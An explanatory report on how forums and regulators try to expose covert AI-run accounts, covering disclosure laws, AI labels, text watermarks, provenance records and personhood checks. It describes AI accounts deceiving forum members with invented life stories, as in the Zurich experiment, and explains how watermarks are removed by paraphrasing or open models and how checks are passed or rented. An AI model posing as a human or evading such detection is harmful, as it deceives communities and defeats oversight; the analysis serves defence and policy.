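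Article 50(4) separately requires deployers, meaning those who use an AI system professionally, to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or consumer safety. This duty could apply to a covert campaign about an election or a medical treatment even if a person posts the text, but it is debatable whether a forum comment counts as informing the public. The duty doesn't apply if someone has reviewed the text and a person is legally responsible for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, so checking for typos is not enough. A hobbyist who runs a covert account is exempt from Article 50(4) because the Act doesn't apply deployers' duties to purely personal use.

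National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. No authority appears to have announced a fine for a covert forum account in the first four months. An authority would first have to learn that the account existed, and Article 50 does not require forums to report such accounts. Large AI companies have so far described their compliance mainly in terms of watermarks, provenance signals and internal governance, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

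### California and China

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, places the duty on the person who uses the bot and none on platforms. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the aim is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Someone who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable under this law.

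The law defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, produced without a person. An automated account that recommends supplements for a seller could therefore break it, but a semi-automated one probably wouldn't. The Zurich experiment wouldn't either, because it didn't involve selling anything or seeking votes. California has since passed other AI disclosure laws, but its AI Transparency Act of 2024 covers images, video and audio rather than text, and a 2025 law covers companion chatbots rather than forum accounts.

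China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, are broader because they apply to AI services, users and platforms. Services that generate text must label it visibly and add a hidden label to the file's metadata. Users who publish AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must check the metadata and mark a post as AI-generated if they find a hidden label. If they don't find one, they must mark the post as possibly AI-generated if the user has declared it as AI-generated, and as suspected of being AI-generated if they find other signs.

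A covert forum account clearly breaks these rules, whether or not a person reviews its posts. But text copied from a chatbot into a comment box loses the file's metadata. If the user doesn't disclose the text's origin, the platform has to look for other signs and is prone to the same errors as any other text detector. An AI service may also provide text without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, although the service must keep records for at least six months. Those records could help investigators who already suspect someone, but they don't help forum members notice a covert account.

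### Whether disclosure can replace detection

The main objection to disclosure rules is that people who intend to deceive will ignore them. The Zurich researchers knew about r/changemyview's rule and broke it for four months. A commercial operator would have even less reason to disclose its AI accounts. If nobody can recognize violations, a forum with a disclosure rule may look the same as one without.

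Disclosure rules help members recognize the AI accounts that comply. Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts, 200 of them AI-run, and half of those are labelled under the rule. Members can recognize these 100 without any test, but the other 100 still have to be found among 9,900 unlabelled accounts. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 98 people. Its precision would be 48%, down from 65% before the labels. Moderators should therefore be more careful about accusing unlabelled accounts after a labelling scheme succeeds.

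A disclosure rule also gives moderators grounds for removing an account that has done nothing else wrong, so they don't have to show that its comments were false or harmful. Without such a rule, a member who admitted that a model wrote all their comments could reasonably object to a ban. The rule matters most when evidence comes from outside the forum, such as a confession or an AI company's report on an influence operation.

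Penalties should deter companies and universities more than they deter anonymous individuals. An operator who thinks only about money will break a rule if the expected gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If that chance is one in 1,000, a €15 million fine has an expected cost of only €15,000. But an organization can be caught even if no one detects its comments. Employees talk, clients keep invoices, and researchers have to describe their methods to publish. The Zurich team's breach of the forum's rules contributed to the scandal that led the team to give up publishing the full study.

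Disclosure rules can therefore replace detection for operators who have a reputation to protect and expect to account for what they did. Communities still need to detect anonymous operators, because the rule has little force against them until someone finds the account.

### What labels do to persuasion

An AI account's arguments may be just as persuasive when it discloses itself. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. Participants' support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

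Almost 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, but the label made no significant difference to how far they changed their minds. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. If the interval contains the true value, the label could have reduced the message's effect by at most a little under a fifth. Older participants, however, were less persuaded by a message with an AI label than by the same message with a human label.

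In other experiments, AI labels lowered people's ratings of the content. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people rated arguments labelled as AI-written as less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written. This doesn't necessarily contradict Gallegos and colleagues, who measured whether people changed their minds. Someone can call an argument weak because a machine wrote it and still move towards its conclusion. Likewise, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a representative sample of British adults, found that labels lowered accuracy ratings but had limited other effects.

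Labels might matter more on a forum than in the Gallegos experiment. The messages in that experiment relied on evidence and expert opinion, which can be convincing whoever presents them, and they concerned policies on which few people had firm views. A label would have exposed the personal stories in the Zurich accounts' comments as invented, and a story about surviving abuse is unlikely to persuade many people who know that a program made it up. Gallegos and colleagues also expect labels to reduce persuasiveness more when messages try to sound human, but nobody appears to have tested this with forum comments.

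### How labels affect trust in unlabelled posts

Labelling some accounts may make people trust unlabelled accounts too much. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an implied truth effect, in which warnings on some items make the others seem more credible. The effect persisted after researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. That research concerned warnings about disputed content, which are harsher than a neutral tag such as [App].

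Most evidence on AI labels comes from studies of images. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports an experiment in which labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated pictures. But the labels also made participants more receptive to false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled ones. Participants seem to have treated the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true, although it only described the picture's origin.

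Forum members who made the same mistake, and assumed that every unlabelled account belongs to a person, would be easier for covert participants to deceive than they were before the labels. In the earlier example with 10,000 accounts, the chance that an unlabelled account is AI-run falls from 2% to about 1%, so members have good reason to be slightly more trusting. But the remaining AI-run accounts are those whose operators chose to hide, so they are probably more dangerous on average than the ones that registered.

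Labels can also make people suspicious of human writing. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, participants read human-written Airbnb profiles. Telling them that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles, and many forums now contain a similar mixture of posts.

### Why honesty can cost more than concealment

People who disclose that they used AI tend to lose others' trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested this in several settings. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory prevented the loss. These experiments concerned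 work rather than forum comments. In journalism, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that only some kinds of AI disclosure lowered readers' trust.

Concealment carries a larger but less certain cost. Schilke and Reimann's findings suggest that people lose even more trust if someone else exposes their use of AI, as an article from the University of Arizona explains. If disclosure costs D, exposure costs E, and the chance of exposure is q, then concealment is cheaper on average whenever

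q < D / E

If exposure harms a member three times as much as disclosure, for example, the member does better by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is above one in three. Few forums could catch that share of AI-assisted comments without accusing many innocent people. A penalty for undisclosed AI use raises E but has little effect when q is close to zero.

When disclosing AI use leads to less trust or deleted posts, the members most likely to disclose are those who care about honesty for its own sake. Other members see them penalized while those who kept quiet lose nothing. Over time, people could learn to hide even harmless uses of AI, which would make covert marketers harder to distinguish from ordinary members.

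A forum can decide how it treats members who admit to using AI, even if it can't easily change how much other members distrust it. Wikipedia makes an exception for copyediting, so an editor has no reason to hide that a model suggested better grammar, whereas a Hacker News member who mentions the same kind of help is admitting to breaking a rule.

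## Watermarks and provenance records for text

Unlike disclosure rules, a watermark doesn't depend on the poster's honesty. The company that runs the model puts a statistical pattern into the wording as the model generates text, and anyone who holds the key can test for it later. Text detectors such as Pangram have no key, so they have to rely on stylistic features typical of a model's writing.

### How a watermark works

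Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, set out a scheme simple enough to work through by hand:

1. Before the model picks a token, software combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a random-looking number.
2. It uses that number to divide the model's vocabulary in two. A share γ of the tokens goes on a favoured list.
3. It raises the score of every favoured token by a constant, δ, and the model then picks a token as usual.
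4. For the next token, the software draws up a new list.

If δ is 2, a favoured token's odds rise about sevenfold. When two words are equally likely and only one is on the list, the model picks the listed word 88% of the time. But a word with a 99% probability keeps at least 93% even if it is off the list, so the model still writes "Obama" after "Barack". Predictable text therefore carries little of the pattern, which builds up where the model has several likely words to choose from.

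To test a text, the key holder reconstructs the lists and counts the favoured tokens. If g of the T tokens are favoured, then

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Someone writing without the key will pick favoured tokens at a rate of about γ by chance. The score z measures how many standard deviations the actual count is above the number expected at that rate.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and 65% of a model's tokens are favoured. In a text of 100 tokens, z is (65 − 50) / 5 = 3, which about one human text in 740 would reach by chance. In a comment of 25 tokens with the same 65%, z is only 1.5, which about one human comment in 15 would reach. A short comment may therefore carry too little evidence to act on, even if a model wrote all of it.

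Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest treating a text as watermarked when z is above 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. If 65% of its tokens are favoured, a typical text needs about 180 tokens to reach that threshold. Their own test used a stronger mark, with 80% of tokens favoured on average, and they detected 98.4% of the 200-token passages that a small model wrote. Most of the misses were predictable texts, such as passages the model had memorized.

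This test's advantage over ordinary text detectors is that its false positive rate barely depends on how a person writes. The favoured lists are random, so someone with a limited vocabulary or a formal style should match them no more often than anyone else. Repetition is an exception, because a phrase that matches once will match every time, so the researchers count each repeated phrase only once.

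### SynthID-Text and textGrain

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google put into its Gemini chatbot in 2024, chooses each token through a tournament between candidates. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) describes the procedure. The model draws candidates from its own probabilities, so a likely token can appear many times. The candidates compete in pairs over 30 rounds, and the one that scores higher on a secret function advances. Thirty rounds would require more than a billion candidates, but the software can get the same result by adjusting the model's probabilities round by round, as *TextSeal* (2026) explains. To test a text, the key holder averages the secret scores of its tokens.

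If the function gives each token a 0 or a 1 with equal chance, the winner of a single round between two different tokens has a 1 three times out of four. This excess of 1s is the evidence of the watermark. When both tokens are the same, the chance stays at one in two and the round adds no evidence, so predictable text is as hard to mark as in the earlier scheme. But averaged over all possible keys, each token keeps the probability the model gave it, whereas raising the scores of favoured tokens makes unlikely words somewhat more common.

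Google's largest published watermark test examined the quality of about 20 million Gemini responses. The watermark changed the rate of thumbs-up ratings by 0.01% and made responses 0.57% slower, according to Hamamoto's *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (2026). People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026).

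These results show that a company can mark text without annoying its users, but not how often anyone could find the mark in a forum comment. Google's own documentation says the mark is less effective on factual answers. *TextSeal*, which proposes a rival watermark, reports that one of SynthID-Text's detectors, which is trained on examples, gets much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text and needs retraining for each new setting. A forum's slang could be unfamiliar to that detector.

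OpenAI developed a watermarking method called textGrain. At each step, the software prepares several versions of the model's probabilities, which favor different tokens but average out to the original. The key selects one version, and the model then makes a fresh random choice from it. OpenAI wanted more control over the balance between detection and variety in the answers to one prompt. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) concludes that this design makes the watermark harder to find, probably because of the extra randomness.

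OpenAI has published detection rates for its text watermark in the 24 official EU languages. At a 1% false positive rate, they range from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish, though the company says it can strengthen the watermark in languages where detection is weaker. If 2% of a forum's comments carried the watermark, 58% of flags would be correct on a Spanish forum and 46% on a Romanian one. If detector scores for marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, a stricter threshold with a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000 would cut the detection rate to about 12% in Spanish and 3% in Romanian. OpenAI also says its method's detection rates were similar to or higher than those of Google's SynthID-Text, so switching to Google's method might not help.

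### What editing does to the mark

Editing hinders watermark detection most in short texts. In Kirchenbauer's scheme, changing one token affects two positions, because each token determines the list of favoured tokens for the next. If someone changes 20 scattered tokens in the 100-token example, 40 positions will contain favoured tokens only at the chance rate. The expected count of favoured tokens falls from 65 to 59, and z falls from 3 to 1.8. The same proportion of changes in a 1,000-token essay lowers z from 9.5 to 5.7, which is still overwhelming evidence of a watermark.

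Hamamoto cites press reports that changing a tenth of the words cut detection in OpenAI's tests from about 92% to 66%. The 92% figure is far above the rates in OpenAI's language comparison, so the two tests must have used different texts or settings. OpenAI says that heavier changes, such as substantial paraphrasing or translation, can make the mark undetectable. Hamamoto also summarizes *Mark My Words*, a comparison of several schemes in which paraphrasing removed even the most robust mark more than 60% of the time, and cites a proof that, under plausible assumptions, no watermark can withstand every determined attempt to remove it.

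Anthropic argues that if someone has replaced every word, it is debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. This is reasonable for an essay but less so for a covert account, because the model's argument and invented life story would still be there after the rewording.

### Why signed records suit files better than comments

A provenance record is a signed note in a file's metadata that can hold more information than a watermark. Most records follow the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which AI companies, camera makers and news organizations use. The record can show which tool made or edited the file and when, and the signature lets anyone check who issued the record and whether someone has altered it since.

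A comment box accepts only characters, so a provenance record has nothing to attach to. ChatGPT can export a PDF with a signed record, but copying a paragraph from the PDF doesn't copy the record. A watermark is part of the text itself, so it is copied with the words.

Images and video can carry a provenance record, but they often lose it before they appear on a forum. When a platform resizes or compresses an upload, it makes a new file, which lacks the record unless the software copies it over. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes. OpenAI therefore also puts an invisible watermark into the pixels of its images, and this watermark can survive some of these changes.

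OpenAI's public checking tool accepts images, audio files and PDFs, but not text. On r/RealOrAI, where few commenters traced a picture to its source, the tool could settle some arguments about OpenAI's images, but members would have to check other companies' images elsewhere. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says fact-checkers have to upload images by hand to each AI provider's own system.

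### What the EU code asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how providers can meet the AI Act's duty to mark their output. Independent experts drafted it, and signing it is voluntary. Images, audio and video generally need both a signed record and an invisible watermark, but free-form text needs only a watermark.

The code requires a watermark only in texts longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. According to the code's glossary, as reported by PPC Land (2026), current techniques can mark a text of that length with at least basic reliability, and the limit should fall as methods improve. For now, the limit exempts most Reddit comments, since most of those that Ibrahim and Zaki studied were under 200 characters, or about 50 tokens.

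Providers must also offer a free way to check for their marks, but for text they may limit access to verified experts, such as regulators, the media, fact-checkers and researchers, until more reliable methods become standard. This limit protects people from confident accusations based on a weak test, but it also prevents most moderators from checking text themselves.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared detector or a common access method, according to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). A moderator with access would then not have to try each company's test in turn. But the combined test needs a strict threshold, because five independent tests, each with a 1% false positive rate, have a 4.9% chance of falsely flagging a comment at least once.

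The code leaves other measures that would help forums optional. Providers may keep a log of their output to compare suspect texts against, if they protect users' privacy. The code also encourages platforms to preserve metadata and providers to make their detectors available inside platforms.

### Which providers mark text, and who can test for it

Providers were slow to adopt text watermarks partly because the first to do so risked losing customers. Willison (2024) quotes a report on OpenAI's internal documents, which describe a 2023 survey of ChatGPT users. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added a watermark and a rival didn't. A rule that covers every provider in the EU reduces this disadvantage.

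Anthropic has gone furthest in watermarking text. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models whose text carries a watermark worldwide, including text that developers request through Anthropic's API (the interface that lets other software use the model). The watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, and it may be unreliable on six older models under some settings.

OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT text only in the EU. API customers anywhere can turn the watermark on, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

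Google already marks most of its AI-generated text, according to Information Age. In 2024, *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* found no sign of the mark in text from the Gemini API, which matched what Google had said. Google has since signed the EU code, so it may now mark API text too. Meta, Microsoft and Mistral have also signed, although signing doesn't show that a company already marks text. Hamamoto found that xAI, which makes Grok, was not on the Commission's list of signatories as of 24 September 2026.

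API coverage matters because automated accounts usually get their text through an API. If the Zurich team repeated its experiment with the same companies' current models, comments from Claude would carry a mark. Comments from OpenAI's models, including the specially trained one, would carry a mark only if the team turned marking on. The team also used Llama, which Meta lets anyone download.

People who run a downloaded model on their own computer control how it picks tokens, so they can leave out the watermark. According to Hamamoto, the researchers behind SynthID-Text acknowledge this gap. The code doesn't close this gap, because providers of models under free and open-source licences can comply by advising users in the documentation not to remove marks. DeepSeek-V3 is one such model, and free detectors of AI text struggled with its comments in Ibrahim and Zaki's test.

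Volunteer moderators can't currently use Anthropic's or OpenAI's text detector. Anthropic gives access to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organizations and EU civil society groups, along with some companies that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI gives access only to research and academic institutions and similar bodies that study the technology. Google has published the code for SynthID-Text, including a detector, but the code doesn't reveal the key used for Gemini's watermark. A forum's most realistic option may be to work with a researcher who has access.

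### What a mark proves, and what its absence proves

Failing to find a watermark in a comment is only weak evidence that a person wrote it, and moderators should not clear an account on that basis. Suppose that 2% of a forum's comments are AI-written, that half of those come from a service that marks its text, and that a test finds the mark in 60% of that half. A comment without a detected mark then has a 1.4% chance of being AI-written, down from 2%. A careful operator can choose a model that leaves no mark, so a negative result gives no reassurance about that operator's comments.

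A detected mark can be strong evidence only if the test is strict. With the numbers above and a 1% false positive rate, only 38% of flagged comments would be AI-written. A stricter test that found 5% of the AI-written comments and wrongly flagged 3 in 100,000 human ones would be correct for 97% of the comments it flagged.

Even a correct flag shows only that a model processed the text. Anthropic says its mark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Light proofreading adds few of the model's own word choices, so the mark may not be detectable. A translation carries the mark throughout because the model chose every word. Someone who writes a comment in Portuguese and has Claude translate it would therefore look the same as a covert participant. OpenAI warned in 2024 that watermarks could stigmatize people who use a model to help them write in English.

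Forgery is another risk. Hamamoto describes research in which outsiders learned to imitate a provider's watermark. Someone could use a forged watermark to make it look as if an innocent member had posted machine-generated text.

A mark is therefore most useful on a forum such as Hacker News, which bans even AI-edited comments, because there it points directly to a rule violation. On a forum that allows translation and editing help, a mark gives moderators a good reason to ask a member how they wrote a comment.

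Watermarks may be more useful for judging accounts than single comments. Human writing matches a secret key's favoured tokens only by chance, and that chance is independent for each new phrase, whereas a person's style carries over between comments. Each comment therefore adds new evidence. Suppose an account posts 20 comments of 50 tokens each, all written by a model that picks favoured tokens 65% of the time. One comment gives a z-score of about 2, while all 20 together give 9.5. If the owner wrote half of the comments without a model, the combined score is still 4.7. Anthropic says it marks all text from its supported models, so even short comments could contribute to the combined score. Reddit could check accounts this way if it had access to the detectors, but neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's current rules seem to allow that.

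## Checks that a person is behind an account

A personhood check tests whether a human is behind an account, ideally without revealing which one. Unlike text detectors and watermark tests, it doesn't examine wording, so writing more convincing comments doesn't help a model pass. But a person can pass the check and still post comments written entirely by a language model. Reddit's Steve Huffman says in Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood* that he wants to know whether a human is using Reddit at that moment, "regardless of the tooling you're using."

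### When Reddit asks for proof

Reddit announced its checks on 25 March 2026, together with the [App] label for permitted bots. It asks for proof only when something about an account suggests automation, such as how quickly it writes or posts, according to a TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot. Reddit also wants to consider members' reports and comments in which one member calls another a bot, according to PPC Land. Huffman expects checks to be rare, and Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* quotes him as saying they won't apply to most users.

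The owner of a suspected account can respond with a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager and unlocked with a fingerprint, a PIN or face recognition such as Apple's Face ID. Engadget reports that Reddit was relying on these methods at first and only considering World ID, an identity system that uses iris scans. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) lists World ID among the available methods, but it cites a report from the day of the announcement, so it is weak evidence that Reddit has since added World ID.

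Reddit asks for official ID only where the law requires it, which may include the UK, Australia and some US states. Those laws concern users' ages rather than bots. Huffman calls official ID the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" option.

Reddit should learn very little about a member from a check. With Face ID, the phone does the face comparison and sends the site only a cryptographic confirmation. When another company runs the check, Reddit promises that it won't learn the member's real identity and that the company won't learn the member's username. Reddit may restrict an account that fails. The owner of an account that passes can still post AI-written text, which Reddit's sitewide rules allow.

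Reddit doesn't appear to have published how many accounts it has checked since March or how many of them failed. Reports on the checks often mention that Reddit removes 100,000 bot accounts a day, but PPC Land notes that these removals began before the checks. In October 2026 Reddit also said it would make people log in to browse the site, partly to curb scraping and automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). A login shows only that somebody has an account. Novaknown found new Reddit accounts on sale for about 9 cents each, so replacing all the accounts Reddit removes in a day would cost about $9,300.

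### What a check adds to suspicion

If a site checks only suspicious accounts, it can't catch an account that nobody suspects. The share of AI-run accounts it catches is the share that come under suspicion multiplied by the share of those that fail the check.

Checks can still prevent many false accusations. Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts, 200 of them AI-run, and its trigger for suspicion flags 60% of the AI-run accounts and 5% of the people. It would flag 120 AI-run accounts and 490 people, so if it banned them all, only 20% of the banned accounts would be AI-run. If it instead asked for proof that a person was behind each flagged account, and 90% of the flagged AI-run accounts and 5% of the flagged people failed or refused, it would restrict 108 AI-run accounts and about 25 people. About 81% of the restricted accounts would then be AI-run. The forum would never check the other 80 AI-run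 accounts, because its trigger missed them.

This gain depends on people taking and passing the check. If 30% of the suspected people failed or refused, the forum would restrict 147 of them and its precision would be only 42%. Some reluctance is likely. PPC Land reports that several Reddit users said they would leave if the site made ID checks mandatory. Another said she lost an Instagram account to a false flag and couldn't get it back even after sending in videos of herself.

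Members might also abuse the reporting system. Someone who dislikes another member's opinions could report them as a bot, perhaps with help from friends, to trigger a check. Huffman described no specific safeguards against this in his post.

### How a personhood credential works

A passkey doesn't limit how many accounts one person can open. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that could. An issuer, such as a government, would give each eligible person at most one. The holder could then show websites that they are a person, and nobody could trace how they used the credential, even if the issuer and the websites pooled their records.

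It may seem impossible for a forum to recognize someone who has already signed up without learning who they are. Cryptographers have known how to do this for decades, and one common design works as follows:

1. The person shows the issuer that they are a real person who has not enrolled before. Part of this happens offline, for instance by appearing in person or presenting a physical document.
2. The person's phone creates a secret number, s. The issuer signs an encrypted form of it without seeing s itself.
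3. When the person joins a forum, the phone combines s with the forum's name to produce a pseudonym, p = F(s, forum). F is a one-way function, so nobody can work backwards from p to s.
4. The phone sends the forum p and a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the forum that p comes from a secret that the issuer signed, but reveals nothing else about the secret.
5. The forum turns the person away if p already belongs to a member or to someone it has banned.

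On any one forum, a person always gets the same pseudonym, p, so they can't open a second account or come back after a ban. On another forum they get a different p, and the two forums can't tell that the pseudonyms belong to one person. The issuer can't tell either, because it never saw s.

Adler and colleagues argue that an AI system can't obtain such a credential by itself, because it would have to pass as a person offline or break the cryptography. They favour several issuers, which might rely on government ID, biometrics or a person's social connections, so that no single organization controls who can take part. But someone could then collect a credential from each, so a forum that accepted five issuers might have to let one person open five accounts.

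Lost phones are another difficulty. If the issuer replaces a lost credential with one that contains a new secret, the holder also gets new pseudonyms, so a banned member could return by reporting a loss. Keeping a backup of the old secret avoids this, but the backup could be stolen.

### World ID and the objections to it

World ID uses a version of this idea. The company behind it, World, enrols people by photographing their irises with a device called the Orb. Iris patterns differ from person to person, so World can limit everyone to one credential. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, explains that World encrypts the record so that the company itself can't read it. To prove themselves later, people use their phone's camera and an app that checks them against the encrypted record.

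Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded World. Adler and Hitzig both listed OpenAI as an affiliation on their paper, but the paper endorses no particular system and says that credentials need not use biometrics. In a press release quoted in PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*, World claims that its technology is the only one that lets people prove they are unique humans without revealing their identity. That claim is doubtful, since Adler and colleagues cite a Person Credential from British Columbia, Canada, as a particularly relevant example of the credentials they have in mind.

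About 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Roughly 1.1 million of them were in North America, fewer than one in 300 people there. By July, World reported more than 18 million verified people, who had used their credentials more than 475 million times, an average of about 26 times each. Zoom and several financial firms adopted its badges in October.

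Reddit had 121.4 million daily users at the end of 2025. Even if everyone with a World ID used Reddit every day, they would make up only about 15% of those users.

Fintech News Singapore reports that regulators in Spain, Portugal and Hong Kong have ordered suspensions over World's handling of biometric data. The Spanish and Portuguese orders, both from 2024, followed complaints that World had scanned minors and that people couldn't withdraw their consent. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner concluded the same year that collecting images of faces and irises was unnecessary and excessive.

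The complaint about consent is hard to resolve because a system that limits people to one credential has to keep a record of who already has one. If World deleted every trace of someone's iris on request, that person could enrol again. World's product chief, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that "everything is open source and auditable." That addresses the worry that the company secretly keeps readable images more than it addresses the complaint about consent.

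### What passing a check proves

The methods differ in what they establish and in how much they would hinder someone who runs many accounts. The table uses the example of an operator with 34 accounts, the number the Zurich team had.

| Method | What passing it proves | What 34 accounts require |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey with a PIN | Someone probably unlocked a device | One device |
| Passkey with Face ID | Someone whose face the phone recognizes unlocked it | One phone |
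| World ID or another personhood credential | A person who can enrol only once is taking part | 34 enrolled people, if the site allows one account each |
| Official ID | A person with a particular legal identity is taking part | 34 people with documents, if the site allows one account each |

None of these methods proves that a person wrote the account's posts, or that the person who passed the check is still there an hour later. The owner of a fully automated account could pass the check and then let the software carry on.

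Novaknown argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed Reddit's check, since each had a researcher behind it. This is almost certainly true for passkeys. If Reddit had asked for proof instead of hiding 21 of the accounts, the researchers could have unlocked a phone for each one and kept posting. A personhood check might have let through accounts that a cruder filter stopped. The other 13 accounts seem to have raised too little suspicion to be checked at all.

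A limit of one account per person would have been a bigger obstacle. The team would have needed 34 enrolled people or a plan that used fewer accounts. Fewer accounts might have handled the same volume, because one active member could post as much as all the accounts did together. But a single account would have put every invented identity into one history, where contradictions would have been much easier to find. A ban would also have lasted, since the same person couldn't have come back under a new name.

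Personhood credentials that limit each person to one account work better against large numbers of accounts than against deception by any one of them. The limit is a serious problem for a marketer who wants to pose as 500 satisfied customers, but it hardly affects someone who has a model write all their posts under a single invented identity.

### Renting a person

An operator who runs out of people can pay for more. Prices for ordinary Reddit accounts give an idea of the cost. On the day Novaknown checked, an account registered in 2022 cost 55.5 cents, or about $19 for 34. Another seller charged 20 cents for a custom comment from an established account and 2 cents for an upvote.

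Credentials tied to real people should cost more, because a seller can't create them in bulk. Adler and colleagues expect malicious actors to struggle to get many of them. A camera check like World's also makes a credential harder to sell outright, since the buyer would need the original holder's face. But the holder could still take the check whenever a customer pays, and some of the agencies that promoted products on r/biohackers were already paying real people to post.

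The Zurich accounts that Reddit didn't hide wrote roughly 115 comments each. If a credential rents for $30 and lasts for that many comments, it adds about 26 cents to the cost of each one. That would be ruinous for a spammer who needs a million comments, but it might not be for a company with a profitable supplement to sell. If moderators ban the account after ten comments, the credential costs $3 per comment, so even a forum with personhood checks gains a lot from detecting covert accounts early.

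The privacy that protects honest holders also protects people who rent out their credentials. If one person's credential supports marketing accounts on 40 websites, neither the issuer nor the websites can link those accounts. A ban from one forum may not deter the holder unless they wanted to use that forum themselves.

### Who would be left out, and what would happen to anonymous speech

A forum could check every account instead of only the suspicious ones, which would also cover the accounts that its filters miss. But then every honest member would have to pass the check. In the earlier example, if 5% of the 9,800 people couldn't or wouldn't pass, the forum would lose 490 members to shut out at most 200 AI-run accounts.

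Each method excludes different people. Official ID excludes those without documents, and passkeys are awkward for people who rely on shared computers. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), World's app is available in more than 150 countries, but its Proof of Human credential requires a visit to an Orb.

Adler and colleagues list unequal access among the main risks of their proposal. Having several kinds of issuer would help, because someone without a passport might have a tax number. A forum could also make verification optional and let people without credentials post under stricter limits. This seems the fairest compromise, but members who have no way to get a credential would come under suspicion if sites used the lack of one to help spot deceptive accounts, as Adler and colleagues hope they will.

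The threat to anonymous speech is harder to judge. Neowin's *Reddit is considering using FaceID and passkeys to prove you're a human* (2026) points out that people use Reddit to confess secrets, ask about sensitive problems and expose wrongdoing. Many would hesitate to do these things right after a face scan, even if the image never left their phone. Supporters can offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but few members can check it, and someone who fears an employer or a government may not take the risk. An issuer also knows who has enrolled, even if it can't see where they use the credential.

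A limit of one account per person would also make it harder to keep sensitive posts separate within a forum. A member who wants advice about an abusive partner often opens a second, temporary account so that nobody connects the post with their usual account. Personhood credentials keep a person's activity on different sites separate, but if a site allows only one pseudonym per person, everything they post there appears under the same name. The site could allow several accounts per credential, but covert operators would get the same allowance.

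Adler and colleagues reply that doing nothing may be worse for anonymity. If AI-run accounts overwhelm online services, companies and governments may insist on identity checks that tie everything a person does online to their legal name. They mention a Chinese government proposal for a national system that would link online activity to legal identities. This is a good argument for personhood credentials over ID checks. It is less persuasive for a forum that could do without any check. Whether a forum could do so depends on how much damage covert accounts are doing there, which nobody can measure well.

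### The relaunched Digg

Digg, a link-sharing site founded in 2004, returned as a competitor to Reddit and closed again on 13 March 2026, after a couple of months in public testing. In *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed the closure on an "unprecedented bot problem". Spammers had noticed as soon as the site opened that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. Staff banned tens of thousands of accounts and used internal and outside tools, but "none of it was enough", and the company could no longer trust the votes and comments on its site.

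Before its relaunch, Digg planned to fight AI spam by combining several ways of verifying users, according to a summary of 9to5Mac's *Digg and Reddit creators relaunch Digg to compete with Reddit*. Digg didn't say in its closing statement which of these methods it used, or whether any of them limited people to one account.

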